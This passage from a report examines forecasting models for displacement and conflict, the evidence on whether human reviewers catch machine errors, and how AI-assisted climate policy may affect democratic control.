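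About 60% of Foresight's forecasts were too low, and having too few supplies usually does more harm than having too many. If lacking supplies for one person is three times as bad as having supplies for one person too many, an agency should prepare for a number of people that the true figure has only a one-in-four chance of exceeding. To find that number, the agency needs the forecast's whole range of uncertainty, not just the most likely value.

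War can also make a yearly forecast outdated before it is published. In April 2026 the council predicted that another 4.2 million people would have to leave their homes by the end of 2027. Arab News' *Forced displacements to soar by 4.2m by 2027, aid group warns* (2026) reports that the forecast left out the war in the Middle East because the model's data ended in 2025.

### Somalia, month by month

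The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, launched Project Jetson in 2017 as an experiment in predicting movements over a shorter period. Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz (2022), in *Predictive modeling of movements of refugees and internally displaced people*, describe their work on it in Somalia. They predicted how many displaced people would arrive in each of 18 regions one and three months ahead, the lead times UNHCR considered right for preparing a response. Their inputs included violent incidents, market prices, rainfall, river levels, vegetation and illness.

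They trained several models on data up to December 2018 and tested them on data from January 2019 to August 2020. For comparison, they calculated simple forecasts such as the average of all past arrivals. The table shows root mean square errors, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses. The average number of arrivals per region per month was 3,255.

| Method | Error 1 month ahead | Error 3 months ahead |
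|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 6,288 | 6,669 |
| Ridge regression | 6,389 | 7,015 |
| Average of all past arrivals | 6,437 | 6,512 |
| Random forest | 6,471 | 6,754 |
| Neural network with memory (LSTM) | 6,555 | 7,195 |
| Same number as 12 months earlier | 8,487 | 8,537 |

The simple average ranked third of 14 methods for forecasts one month ahead and first for three months ahead, although it used no data on war, prices or rain. The LSTM's error was only 1,377 on its training data because it had fitted chance patterns that did not recur. None of the better models predicted the full size of sudden surges, which agencies most need to know about.

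Whether such a model looks useful can depend on what it is compared with. If Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz had compared their models only with a forecast that repeated the previous month's arrivals, which had an error of 8,594, all their models would have looked successful. They tried 70 simple forecasts, far more than most researchers do. In an earlier study, *Forecasting Internally Displaced Population Migration Patterns in Syria and Yemen* (2018), machine learning beat both the last observed value and a historical average. Learned models can therefore improve on simple forecasts in some wars, though in that study their detection of spikes still had room for improvement.

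Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz still think machine learning is worth pursuing, because an average of past arrivals can never predict a change from past patterns. They are right about averages, but an agency should wait for evidence that a model can predict such changes before relying on it. They suggest training models specifically to detect large changes. *An Early Warning Model for Forced Displacement* (Henningsen, 2025) describes a newer UNHCR model that also uses classification instead of predicting a count. It combines conflict forecasts with economic and political data to monitor flows of refugees and asylum seekers. Henningsen writes that models can now forecast conflict with high accuracy, and that it is harder to know which events will make large numbers of people leave.

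### How accurate are conflict warnings?

The claim of high accuracy depends on what counts as a conflict. The Water, Peace and Security partnership's Global Early Warning Tool uses machine learning and 15–20 indicators to predict conflict over the next 12 months in parts of Africa, the Middle East and Asia. The partnership's *WPS Global Early Warning Tool June 2021 Quarterly Update* (2021) defines conflict as at least ten deaths in a local district within the year.

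HCSS's *WPS Global Early Warning Tool March 2021 Quarterly Update* (2021), from a Dutch research institute, says that the tool successfully forecasts 86% of future conflicts, but that it does better on conflicts already under way than on new ones. A tool can reach 86% and still miss most new conflicts. Suppose that 100 districts will have a conflict next year, and that 80 of them have one now. Anyone who predicts that those 80 will continue catches 80% of next year's conflicts without a model. A tool that catches those 80 and six of the 20 new ones reaches 86%, but misses 70% of the new ones. The percentage also leaves out false alarms, which a diplomat deciding where to send mediators would need to know about.

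Water, Peace and Security promised in its launch announcement, *Significant risk of water-related conflict*, that the tool would help experts defuse conflicts before they turn violent. That requires forecasting new conflicts, which is what the tool does worst.

Researchers can better test such claims by requiring forecasts before the events take place. VIEWS, a conflict forecasting project led from Oslo and Uppsala, did this in a competition (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025, *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*). Thirteen teams used data up to April 2024 to predict monthly deaths from July 2024 to June 2025 in armed conflicts involving a state. They could make predictions for countries, for squares of about 55 by 55 km in Africa and the Middle East, or for both.

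The teams had to give a probability for each possible death toll, because an average can hide the main danger. For example, a place with constant low-level violence and a 60% chance of two deaths has the same average death toll, 1.2, as a peaceful place with a 1% chance of a massacre that kills 120.

The organisers compared the entries with a benchmark called Conflictology, which bases its forecasts on past violence. In February 2025, with several months of the challenge left, this benchmark led the rankings for both countries and squares, according to PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute that organised the challenge. In the previous competition, where entrants forecast changes in the number of deaths, most models did worse on common measures than a forecast of no change. Hegre and colleagues note that even very sophisticated models tend to miss outbreaks in previously peaceful places.

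Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, whose model was one of the closest challengers for the squares, have since published a more favourable evaluation, *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025). Their models consistently beat benchmarks that use conflict history, up to a year ahead. The differences were tiny in absolute terms, partly because violence is so rare. Fewer than 0.4% of the monthly observations for the squares in their training data include any deaths, so almost every correct forecast is zero. The researchers simulated forecasts of varying quality and concluded that such small differences probably reflect sizeable improvements. Their models' lead was clearest when only countries and years with violence were compared. That comparison seems less useful to a government, which doesn't know in advance which countries will have violence and would also have to deal with false alarms in the others.

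The best forecast horizon is also uncertain. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) tests forecasts over six months and argues that 12 months is probably too far ahead to predict reliably how a conflict will develop. This objection applies less to the Water, Peace and Security tool, because it only has to predict whether ten people will die within the year, not in which month.

### Do rainfall and drought data help?

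The evidence on climate variables is indirect, and most of it suggests that they add little once a model has data on where violence or displacement has already occurred. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) introduced HydraNet, a neural network that uses only the places and times of past violence. On the paper's main measure, HydraNet predicted all three types of violence better than an older VIEWS model that used political and economic data. Mittermaier and colleagues also included climate and vegetation data in their models, but they note that conflict history usually has by far the most predictive power. In Somalia, models with rainfall, river and vegetation data did little or no better than an average of past arrivals.

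None of these comparisons isolates the effect of climate data. HydraNet differs from the older model in its design as well as its inputs, and the Somali models might have done even worse without rainfall. A proper test would train the same model twice, with and without the climate variables, and compare the two versions' forecasts of new displacement or new violence. Until researchers run this test on the main systems, claims that a forecast is better because it includes climate data are premature.

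Climate can have a large effect on people's lives even if adding climate data makes a forecast only slightly more accurate. As of December 2018, drought accounted for 22% of displacement in Somalia and conflict for 33%. But if droughts return to the same regions, an average of past arrivals already includes their effect. A drought that kills livestock may also affect food prices, so rainfall data adds little to a model that already uses those prices. A useful predictor is also not necessarily a cause. Water, Peace and Security states that it does not know or claim that water shocks drive conflict, and that it includes them because they matter for planning on the ground.

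### Why people are harder to predict than floods

Migration is hard to predict partly because people rarely move for one reason. A Somali herder may lose animals to drought, go into debt and leave only when armed men take over the road to the market. An observer who asks why she left has to record one main cause, so a model trained on those records is trained on a simplified account. Similar circumstances also lead to different outcomes. Mittermaier and colleagues write that researchers know many factors that raise the risk of conflict, but no combination that is enough to cause it.

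Worse conditions don't always lead more people to move. A moderate drought may persuade a family to send a son to the city, while a severe one may leave them unable to pay his bus fare. A model in which migration rises steadily with hardship will predict the most arrivals from places where people are trapped. Few people may arrive from the places in greatest need, so an agency that sends supplies only to where people arrive will miss those who couldn't leave.

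The data are also worst where the need is likely to be greatest. UNHCR's figures for Somalia come from observers at checkpoints and camps, who can't work where it isn't safe. When a region had no records for a month, Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz couldn't tell whether nobody had arrived or nobody had counted. They treated those months as missing and left them out of training, which was sensible but may have removed some of the worst months. In Sanaag, the region with the largest gaps, 53% of the monthly figures were missing. Conflict data have a similar problem because they rely heavily on news reports. If reporters can't reach a district, a massacre there may never enter the data, and a model that predicts peace will then be scored as correct.

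Policy can change the outcome too. Suppose a model predicts that 10,000 people will arrive in a town. An agency responds by sending food to the villages they are leaving, and only 4,000 come. The forecast looks 6,000 too high, though it may have been accurate and useful. If a government closes the road instead, the number of arrivals may be the same, but the other 6,000 people may be in danger. A researcher who has only the number of arrivals can't distinguish these cases from a bad forecast. Agencies should record what they did in response to each prediction. They rarely do this now for expert guesses.

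### Relief supplies or a stronger border

The Danish Refugee Council uses Foresight for its own planning, and others use it too. According to PreventionWeb, Jade Kahhaleh, who coordinates the Syrian advocacy network WeExist, used the tool in 2021 to help research how displacement affects civil society in Syria. The forecast gave the network numbers it could use to press for action.

The best argument for using these models is that agencies have to predict displacement anyway. Field offices guess whenever they request budgets and supplies, often without recording how they reached their estimates. Outsiders can at least measure a published model's errors. Its forecasts could also support cash payments before people leave, as flood forecasts already do. Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz stress that a model should be judged against the decisions staff would otherwise make, rather than by its absolute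 accuracy. By that standard, even the simple average, which would cost almost nothing, might be an improvement in some offices.

A government that expects 20,000 people to reach its border next month can stock blankets or build fences. According to a University of Notre Dame case study of Jetson, some states have wanted to predict migration so they could welcome refugees properly, and others so they could keep them out. The Water, Peace and Security launch announcement lists defence experts among the tool's intended users, alongside development and disaster-response staff. The Danish and Dutch foreign ministries support Foresight, though this isn't evidence that either government has used it against refugees. Documented misuse of these tools is hard to find. But governments that fund relief also decide who may enter, so they could use predictions against refugees without anyone stealing the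 data.

The main human-rights objection is that a state could use a forecast to stop people before they reach the border and ask for asylum, so that no court hears their cases. Forecasts can also harm whole groups. If a map marks a district as a future source of violence or migrants, officials may refuse visas to everyone from there, although the model has no information about them as individuals. Legal rules on AI in migration tend to focus on systems that assess individuals, so they may not cover this harm.

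Projects have adopted several safeguards, mostly to protect data and quality. UNHCR first shared its Somali data in a secure file, and staff had to combine individual records into totals before moving them to a shared server. PRIO (2026) reports that VIEWS uses only public information and handles no personal data. Foresight also uses open data. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Reviewing the Danish Refugee Council's Foresight Model* describes an outside review that the council helped to pilot. The full process has five steps, including a technical review, a plan for how the organisation will use the model, and an ethical review. UNHCR warns on Jetson's website that it does not endorse the accuracy of any analysis based on the predictions.

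Removing personal data protects individual refugees from being looked up, but it doesn't stop a border force from reading the total. The disclaimer protects UNHCR more than it protects refugees. An ethical review seems more promising because reviewers can ask who will receive the output and what they are likely to do with it. The review would be stronger if the agency had to repeat it whenever a new user, such as an interior ministry, asked for access.

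Publishing a forecast lets researchers check it and refugees' advocates use it, but border forces can use it too. Agencies should probably decide what to publish based on how detailed the forecast is. A yearly total for a whole country helps with budgeting but is of little use to a patrol, so agencies can publish it with few worries. A monthly forecast for one crossing point could help a relief team place water and medicine, but it could help a patrol just as much. Agencies should share forecasts that detailed only with organisations that agree in writing not to use them to stop people from seeking protection, and later publish the errors so that others can judge the model.

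## Do human overseers catch a machine's mistakes?

In most of the systems described so far, a person can reject what the software recommends. An analyst can delete a methane flag, a grid operator can ignore a proposed layout, and a relief official can question a displacement forecast. This only helps if the person can tell bad advice from good. Experiments suggest that people often can't, although this depends heavily on the task and on their skill at it.

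### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, for example by choosing a layout that overloads a line. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the software raised no alarm, for example when an analyst opens only the images it flagged. Mosier and Skitka introduced the concept of automation bias in the 1990s. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, one way to measure the bias is to count how often people switch from a correct judgement to the software's wrong one. The study also reports conflicting findings on whether time pressure makes the bias worse.

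Newer systems haven't removed the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on a labelling task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI.

Very accurate software can make people less careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors from over-relying on automation when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Some of this is sensible, since checking a tool as closely after 1,000 correct outputs as after ten would waste time, but it leaves people less prepared when a tool they trust makes a mistake.

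Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when evidence suggests it is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

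Training may reduce both tendencies. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify a target, gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answer. The cadets were better at judging when to trust the algorithm than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. But the cadets had volunteered for a short survey for a little course credit, and they may have differed from the public in ways other than training, so the study can't show that training made the difference.

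### Fading attention and skill

People who watch for a rare signal detect it less often the rarer it is and the longer they watch, according to research summarised in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026). This is a problem for people who oversee a reliable system, because it rarely fails. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) explained both complacency and automation bias by how people divide their attention. On this view, a reviewer with several other tasks may use her time sensibly and still miss an important mistake.

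A visible failure seems to restore attention only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised AI agents whose work sometimes contained a hidden defect. Participants resolved 12 of 24 defects that came in the task right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the paper calls the effect suggestive. Participants were also often very confident after missing a defect, and seeing the previous round's results did not correct this. A reviewer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that she is doing the job well.

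Overseers can also lose skill gradually. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation. The more a system does, the less practice its operators get, and the less able they are to take over when it fails. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that this now applies to AI agents. They say that users approve so many requests that they stop reading them closely, and that users gradually lose the expertise they would need to judge them. This is a position paper, and much of the recent evidence it cites comes from writing and programming. Flood forecasters may not lose skill at the same rate, but they would have little chance to notice the loss if their software rarely failed.

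### People, machines and both together

The broadest evidence comes from experiments that compare people alone, a machine alone and the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

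*g* = (average score of the combination − average score of the alternative) / standard deviation.

A value of 0.5 means the combination did better by half the typical spread of scores. The table also includes a larger analysis by the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*), which covers generative AI and uses almost entirely different studies.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
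|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

So people did better with a machine's help than without it, but on average the stronger of the two, working alone, would have done better than both together.

The 2024 average combines two opposite results. When people alone were better than the machine, the combination beat both (*g* = +0.46). When the machine was better, adding a person made the result worse than the machine's own (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe a study that used the same set-up for different tasks. The machine was right 73% of the time both in spotting fake hotel reviews and in classifying birds. People alone judged 55% of the reviews correctly, and the combination 69%. For birds, the figures were 81% and 90%.

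Their explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the machine's. This seems plausible, but it is a problem for human oversight because it suggests that reviewers help most where they could do the job better than the software, and that they may start to do harm as the software becomes better than they are.

Results in the 2024 analysis also depended on the type of task. Combinations showed a loss when people chose between fixed options (−0.27), as when approving a plan or ordering an evacuation. They showed a gain when people created something open-ended, such as a text (+0.19), but that result could be due to chance. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the machine's input, so the losses come from an arrangement much like ordinary human oversight.

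There were signs that newer systems might do better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022–23, taken alone, showed no overall effect in either direction. The 2026 analysis does not support that hope, although it has weaknesses. Its comparison with the better of the two rests on only 171 of its 1,955 results. AI agents also found the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

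In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. That division of work fits a control room where software searches for layouts and an operator considers the maintenance crew. The finding is only a correlation, and Vaccaro and colleagues call for controlled experiments to test it.

### When is a fallible reviewer worth having?

These averages mostly measure how well people do a task overall, but a reviewer may be there to prevent a few very serious mistakes. Suppose a system makes 400 recommendations, 20 of which are wrong. A reviewer catches ten of the errors but also wrongly overrules 5% of the 380 sound recommendations, which introduces 19 new errors. The total rises from 20 errors to 29.

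She can still be worth having if the errors she catches cost more than the errors she introduces. Let *e* be the share of advice that is wrong, *h* the share of wrong advice she catches, and *f* the share of sound advice she overrules. If each error she catches saves *S*, and each one she introduces costs *K*, review pays when

*ehS* > (1 − *e*)*fK*, or *S*/*K* > (1 − *e*)*f* / (*eh*).

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 0.95 × 0.05 / (0.05 × 0.5) = 1.9. An error she catches must cost at least 1.9 times as much as one she introduces, before counting her salary and any delay.

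In the flood example, moving the district's food stocks costs $100,000 and saves $1 million if a flood comes. Suppose the software advises leaving the stocks in place all 400 times, and a flood follows each of the 20 wrong recommendations. The reviewer moves the stocks before ten of these floods, for a net saving of $9 million. She also moves them needlessly 19 times, which costs $1.9 million. Her decisions leave the district $7.1 million better off, although they make the advice less accurate.

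Now suppose that the software advises moving the stocks every time, and is wrong the 20 times no flood comes. The same reviewer overrules it and prevents ten of the unnecessary moves, which saves $1 million. But she also overrules it before 19 floods, leaving the stocks in their path at a net cost of $17.1 million. She is as skilled as in the first example, but here the district would be $16.1 million better off without her.

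The balance also changes with the software and with her attention.

| Case (400 recommendations) | Errors removed | Errors introduced | Review pays if *S*/*K* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of advice is wrong | 20 | 18 | 0.9 |
| 5% is wrong | 10 | 19 | 1.9 |
| 1% is wrong | 2 | about 20 | 9.9 |
| 5% is wrong, but she catches only a tenth of it | 2 | 19 | 9.5 |
| 5% is wrong, and she overrules only 1% of sound advice | 10 | about 4 | 0.4 |

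The same reviewer is therefore harder to justify when the machine is better, even if her attention doesn't fade. Cutting her rate of mistaken overrulings from 5% to 1% helps as much as catching five times as many errors, which is impossible if she already catches more than a fifth of them.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives a more optimistic calculation. If a person misses 20% of hazards and an AI system misses 40%, both miss the same hazard only 8% of the time (0.2 × 0.4). This is a reason to let even a mediocre machine check people's work. But the multiplication is valid only if their errors are unrelated. If an official and a flood model rely on the same broken river gauge, they will tend to be wrong together. The calculation also leaves out false alarms, which caused the problem in the example above.

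### The wildfire experiment

Some researchers have tried to spare people from having to decide when to trust a machine. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that removes the options it rates as poor and lets a person choose from the rest.

The researchers tested this with a wildfire game on a map of 100 tiles. At each step, the player puts out the fire on one tile. The other fires can spread to neighbouring healthy tiles, more easily where there are more trees, and each burns out after three steps. The game ends when nothing is burning, and the score is the number of healthy tiles left.

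The researchers first trained a program to play the game by reinforcement learning, using 150,000 practice games. At each step, the program scores every burning tile from 0 for the worst choice to 1 for the best. The player may choose only tiles that score within ε of the best score, apart from a small random adjustment. Suppose five tiles score 1, 0.95, 0.88, 0.4 and 0. If ε is 0.1, the player can choose either of the first two. If ε is 0, the player can choose only the top-scoring tile, and if ε is 1, the player can choose any of the five.

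The researchers recruited 1,600 people online and paid them £9 an hour, with double pay for the top 10%. Each person completed a tutorial and then played ten games, with ε varying between games. The researchers also used these data to test a separate algorithm that can find a good value of ε without trying every value equally often.

With the best setting, around 0.1, players with support scored 29.65% better than people playing without help and 2.31% better than the machine alone. The score subtracts a point for each tile that catches fire and gives slightly less weight to later losses. Roughly, if an unaided player lost 50 tiles, a player with support would lose about 35 and the machine alone about 36. Most of the benefit therefore came from the machine, and people saved less than one more tile.

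That small gain is still notable because the machine was much better than unaided players, and in that situation combinations of people and machines usually do worse than the machine alone. One possible reason, which the experiment didn't test, is that the narrowing prevented people's worst mistakes but left them the close calls, where the machine's ranking was least reliable. The gain over the machine was statistically significant, but the researchers picked the best setting after seeing the results for all of them, which can exaggerate a margin of 2%.

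Straitouri and colleagues call the task a toy game and question how far the result generalises. The players were not firefighters, and nothing real was at stake. Real fire commanders may have information the software lacks, such as that a road is blocked, so they could contribute more than the players did. But they could also lose more, because this design stops them from choosing an option the machine has removed, even if it is the right one. The experiment is good evidence that people and machines can work well together, but it provides little evidence about whether people can catch a machine's serious errors.

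### What happens with experts?

There is much less evidence from people doing climate-related work. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) tested an early machine learning tool in a realistic replica of a power grid control room. The tool suggested how to prevent overloads and voltage problems if a line or transformer failed. The pilot study had one participant, who worked through seven scenarios with the tool and without it.

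The operator trusted the tool less than the written procedures in most scenarios, and he often avoided it. He had good reasons to, because it identified parts of the grid by number, while operators use names, and it recommended cutting off customers too often, although he solved every scenario without doing so. Yet in at least one scenario he reached a better solution with the tool and still didn't trust it. One operator's case can't show how often operators reject good advice, but it does show that rejecting advice is sometimes sound judgement rather than aversion to algorithms.

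The larger user test at TenneT did not include any bad advice. There is more data on hurricane forecasters, but no experiment that deliberately gave them bad advice. In 2025, DeepMind's model predicted Atlantic storm tracks more accurately than the official forecasts one and three days ahead, even though the forecasters could see its output. This resembles the losses in the meta-analyses. But average errors don't show how often forecasters caught a bad model run or rejected a good one. Researchers could measure this by giving forecasters past storms with some deliberately faulty model runs mixed in.

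Experts in other fields make both kinds of mistake. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study in which AI predictions failed to improve radiologists' average performance because the radiologists gave them too little weight. It also cites a study in which consultants using AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get a task right when the task was just beyond the AI's abilities.

The methane analysts, who reject most of the flags they review, are the most encouraging case. Unlike most overseers, they see errors often and have earlier images of the same place to help find them. Someone who sees one bad recommendation a year doesn't get the same practice at spotting errors or the same reminder to look for them.

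### Is the reviewer there to take the blame?

In a 2022 critique, Ben Green argued that policymakers assume people can oversee government algorithms but don't check whether they can. Agencies can then adopt flawed software, point to the human reviewer as a safeguard, and avoid responsibility when the software causes harm. The reviewer may take the blame for a decision she had no real chance to change.

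Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) build on this argument in *Humanwashing*, comparing the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing because it can make a system look safe without explaining what the person does. They argue that the loop metaphor suits a robot, since information flows from its sensors to an operator and instructions flow back. In a typical decision system, a person accepts or rejects a recommendation, and the software may get no feedback. They suggest asking what effect the person has and what evidence there is for it.

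Suppose an official has to review 60 evacuation recommendations an hour. She sees only a risk score for each, and must explain rejections, but not approvals, to her manager. If she approves a bad recommendation, the record will show that a qualified person reviewed it, but it won't include the people who set her workload and chose the software.

This is a convincing account of how oversight can go wrong, but Wilson and colleagues don't count cases, so it doesn't show that most reviewers are in this position. The 2024 meta-analysis they cite did find losses from combining people and AI where the machine was stronger. But where people were stronger, the combination did better than either alone, so human review isn't always for show. Their question about evidence is still a good one, and few of the organisations described so far could answer it with numbers.

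### What a reviewer needs

Defenders of human oversight reply that it works when the reviewer has information, time, competence and the power to act. *Keeping an Eye on AI* treats monitoring as signal detection, which means telling real warning signs from background noise. A standard formula from that field shows why good intentions are not enough:

*d*′ = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*).

Here *h* and *f* are again the shares of wrong and sound advice that the reviewer overrules, and *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve. *d*′ measures how well she can tell wrong advice from sound advice. In the example, *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.05) is −1.64, so *d*′ is 1.64. If her manager tells her to be more suspicious, she will overrule more of both, but *d*′ will stay the same unless she also gets better at telling them apart.

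| Reviewer | Wrong advice caught (of 20) | Sound advice overruled (of 380) |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example (*d*′ = 1.64) | 10 | 19 |
| More suspicious (*d*′ = 1.64) | 16 | 76 |
| Better informed (*d*′ = 3) | 15 | 4 |

An overseer benefits most from information the software doesn't have or an easy way to check its output. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations from AI software can make people rely on it too much, but they reduce overreliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A reviewer can easily check a grid layout with a power-flow calculation, but needs reports from people on the ground to check a displacement forecast.

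Information helps a reviewer only if she has time to look at it. Competence is harder to secure than time, because the meta-analyses suggest that she should be good at the task herself, while automation takes away the practice that would keep her good at it. Power to act requires more than a reject button, since she will usually approve if she has to justify rejections but not approvals, or if she has no alternative plan to put in place.

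Few climate decisions meet all four conditions. TenneT's operators come fairly close when they plan the next day. They have about an hour to decide, long experience, a separate calculation and the authority to refuse. The duty team at the Maeslant Barrier has the authority, but little time or practice. A minister reading the results of an economic model has plenty of time and full authority, but will leave office long before anyone can tell whether the model was right.

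## Does reliance on these systems weaken democratic control of climate policy?

A careful reviewer can reject bad advice but can't choose an option the software left out. Voters, who are even further from the software, can argue about a flood plan or a carbon tax, but they rarely learn which options a model had filtered out before the minister saw a list.

In *Anticipating the Challenges of AI in Climate Governance*, Machen and Pearce (2025) expect machine learning to weaken democratic control in three ways: fewer policy options will reach public debate, fewer experts and citizens will be able to contribute, and it will be harder to tell who is responsible. They base this prediction mostly on criticism of AI in other fields and have not measured these effects in climate policy.

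### How control could slip away

A program can compare options only on the measures in its data. Suppose a ministry's program compares three ways of farming a valley. Targeted fertiliser gives 8 tonnes of grain and 1.5 tonnes of emissions per hectare, light fertiliser gives 7 and 1.2, and the traditional rotation of crops and pasture gives 6.5 and 1.8. The program drops the rotation because targeted fertiliser beats it on both measures. Local farmers may know that the rotation stops the soil from washing away in wet years, but nobody put that in the data, so the minister chooses between the two fertiliser options.

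The weights a program gives to different goals can narrow the choice in the same way, and so can old data. Machen and Pearce cite research on Louisiana's 2017 coastal plan, which found that the planning dealt with flood risk unevenly along existing lines of race and vulnerability. A learning system trained on such plans could repeat the pattern.

They also expect people who understand the software to gain influence. They say this happened when integrated assessment models entered policymaking, as modellers and statisticians gained influence over physicists and field ecologists. Machine learning could shift influence further, towards software engineers and a few companies in the United States and China.

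Citizens could lose influence too. Machen and Pearce report that policymakers in Tokyo use ChatGPT to prepare policy, for example to sort information and draft text. If a language model sorted 10,000 letters from residents into eight topics, an objection that fit none of the topics might never reach an official.

Responsibility is harder to trace when many organisations contribute to a decision. Suppose a neighbourhood floods because a model rated its risk as low. The ministry set the safety target, a university supplied the elevation data, a company trained the model, and a regional office built barriers where the model recommended them. Each made a defensible choice, and residents don't know whom to hold responsible when they vote.

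Forecasts can also draw attention away from causes. A map of likely conflicts over water shows where violence may break out. A government using the map may ask how to contain the violence but not who used up the water. Machen and Pearce fear that this habit could weaken the principle that the polluter pays.

### Is machine learning the cause?

Much of this happened before anyone used machine learning in climate policy. DICE, which has no neural network, builds a value choice into its discount rate. The Louisiana plan and the growing influence of modellers also predate widespread machine learning, and Machen and Pearce describe AI as the latest in a series of "black boxes". Expert committees can drop options without using a computer. *Potential negative effects of artificial intelligence in Kazakhstan's public sector* cites research that traces the most serious harms of government AI more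 to the institutions that authorise and use it than to isolated technical failures.

Machine learning makes some of these problems worse. A critic of DICE can find the damage formula, change one number and run the model again, but a neural network has no single line that shows how much weight a poor district gets. Software is also cheap enough to use for thousands of small decisions that no parliament will debate.

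But these systems can also widen the choice. *Equity-Preserving Public Health Resource Allocation Using Multi-Objective Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a study from Thailand, describes a learning system that shows the trade-offs between goals instead of merging them into one score. In the farming example, adding soil loss as a third measure would bring the rotation back as an option. A ministry would have to ask the farmers first, though, and an algorithm cannot ensure that it does.

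Machine learning can also reveal who is responsible for environmental damage. Satellite alerts can show which company is leaking methane or which landowner is clearing forest. Machen and Pearce agree, but argue that this visibility improves accountability only where governance is strong. The low response rate to methane alerts supports their argument. They add that the same monitoring can help indigenous communities document their land, or help others watch and attack those communities.

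### Would open models let more people take part?

An open model would let a town council or an opposition party use its own assumptions to test a government's plan. This is realistic for small models, such as the methane detector that runs on a laptop, but less so for the largest language models, which need far more computing power. Neff (2025) argues in *Can Democracy Survive AI?* that AI inherently tends towards centralisation and control. That seems too strong for a small public model, although a town would still need staff to run the published code.

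Access to evidence also does not give people a say in decisions. The chatbot ChatClimate answers questions using IPCC reports. A farmer could use it to learn how the IPCC expects the climate in her region to change, but that would not give her any more influence over irrigation policy.

Britain has held climate assemblies, in which members of the public discuss climate policy, and run My2050, a programme that asked people to plan emission cuts to 2050. According to Machen and Pearce, both showed that public engagement can be powerful but loses legitimacy if experts offer too narrow a range of options. Citizens therefore need to be able to propose options for the modellers to test, as well as choose from those the experts offer.

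People can also help design the software. In the WeBuildAI project, participants helped design an algorithm for transporting donated food. *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (Sætra, 2020) reports that the service became more efficient and that people saw its results as fairer. This is encouraging, although people who distribute food probably agree on their goal more than people debating a carbon tax do.

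*Artificial intelligence, climate change and innovative democratic governance* argues that digital tools could make larger-scale public participation fast enough for climate policy. People who have had a say may resist a policy less, which would save time later, so governments may not have to choose between listening to people and acting quickly. The argument is plausible, but it needs to be tested on a policy that places a real burden on people, such as building a new power line.

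### Could an emergency justify less democracy?

In the 17th century, Thomas Hobbes argued that people need a ruler with absolute power, whom he called Leviathan, to protect them from one another. In *Green Leviathan or the Poetics of Political Liberty*, Coeckelbergh (2021) asks whether climate change could lead to a green Leviathan. In his scenario, AI governs the Earth because people left to themselves would ruin it. In *Freedom in the Anthropocene* (2023), he calls this science fiction but uses it to show a dilemma. If everyone does as they like, the climate gets worse. An authoritarian government might cut emissions, but people would lose their freedom.

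A canteen can nudge people toward vegetarian food by listing that dish first, without forbidding anything, and AI could adjust thousands of such choices for each person. Coeckelbergh objects that nudges bypass people's own reasoning and that somebody else has decided what is good for them. He prefers to redefine freedom as what people are actually able to do with their lives, including living in health and taking part in politics. By this definition, a carbon tax may protect one kind of freedom even though it limits another. Ritter (2022), in *Freedom in the Age of Climate Change*, finds this perspective valuable but asks whether the strong, democratic global institutions it requires are politically possible.

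In *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, Mittiga (2021) argues that a legitimate government has to keep people safe and use power in ways they can accept, which today usually means respecting democracy and individual rights. A government can normally do both, but when the two conflict, Mittiga puts safety first, because democracy can't survive for long amid great scarcity and insecurity. He points out that a referendum in Washington State and protests in France defeated even modest carbon taxes. If climate change becomes dangerous enough, he thinks a government might be justified in restricting meat, censoring climate denial or overturning a referendum like Washington's.

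Mittiga intends this as a warning to act before emergency measures become necessary, not as an endorsement of them. He suggests that such measures should be necessary, have a reasonable chance of success and go no further than the crisis requires. Another body could also review them regularly, as the Roman Senate did with a dictator's powers.

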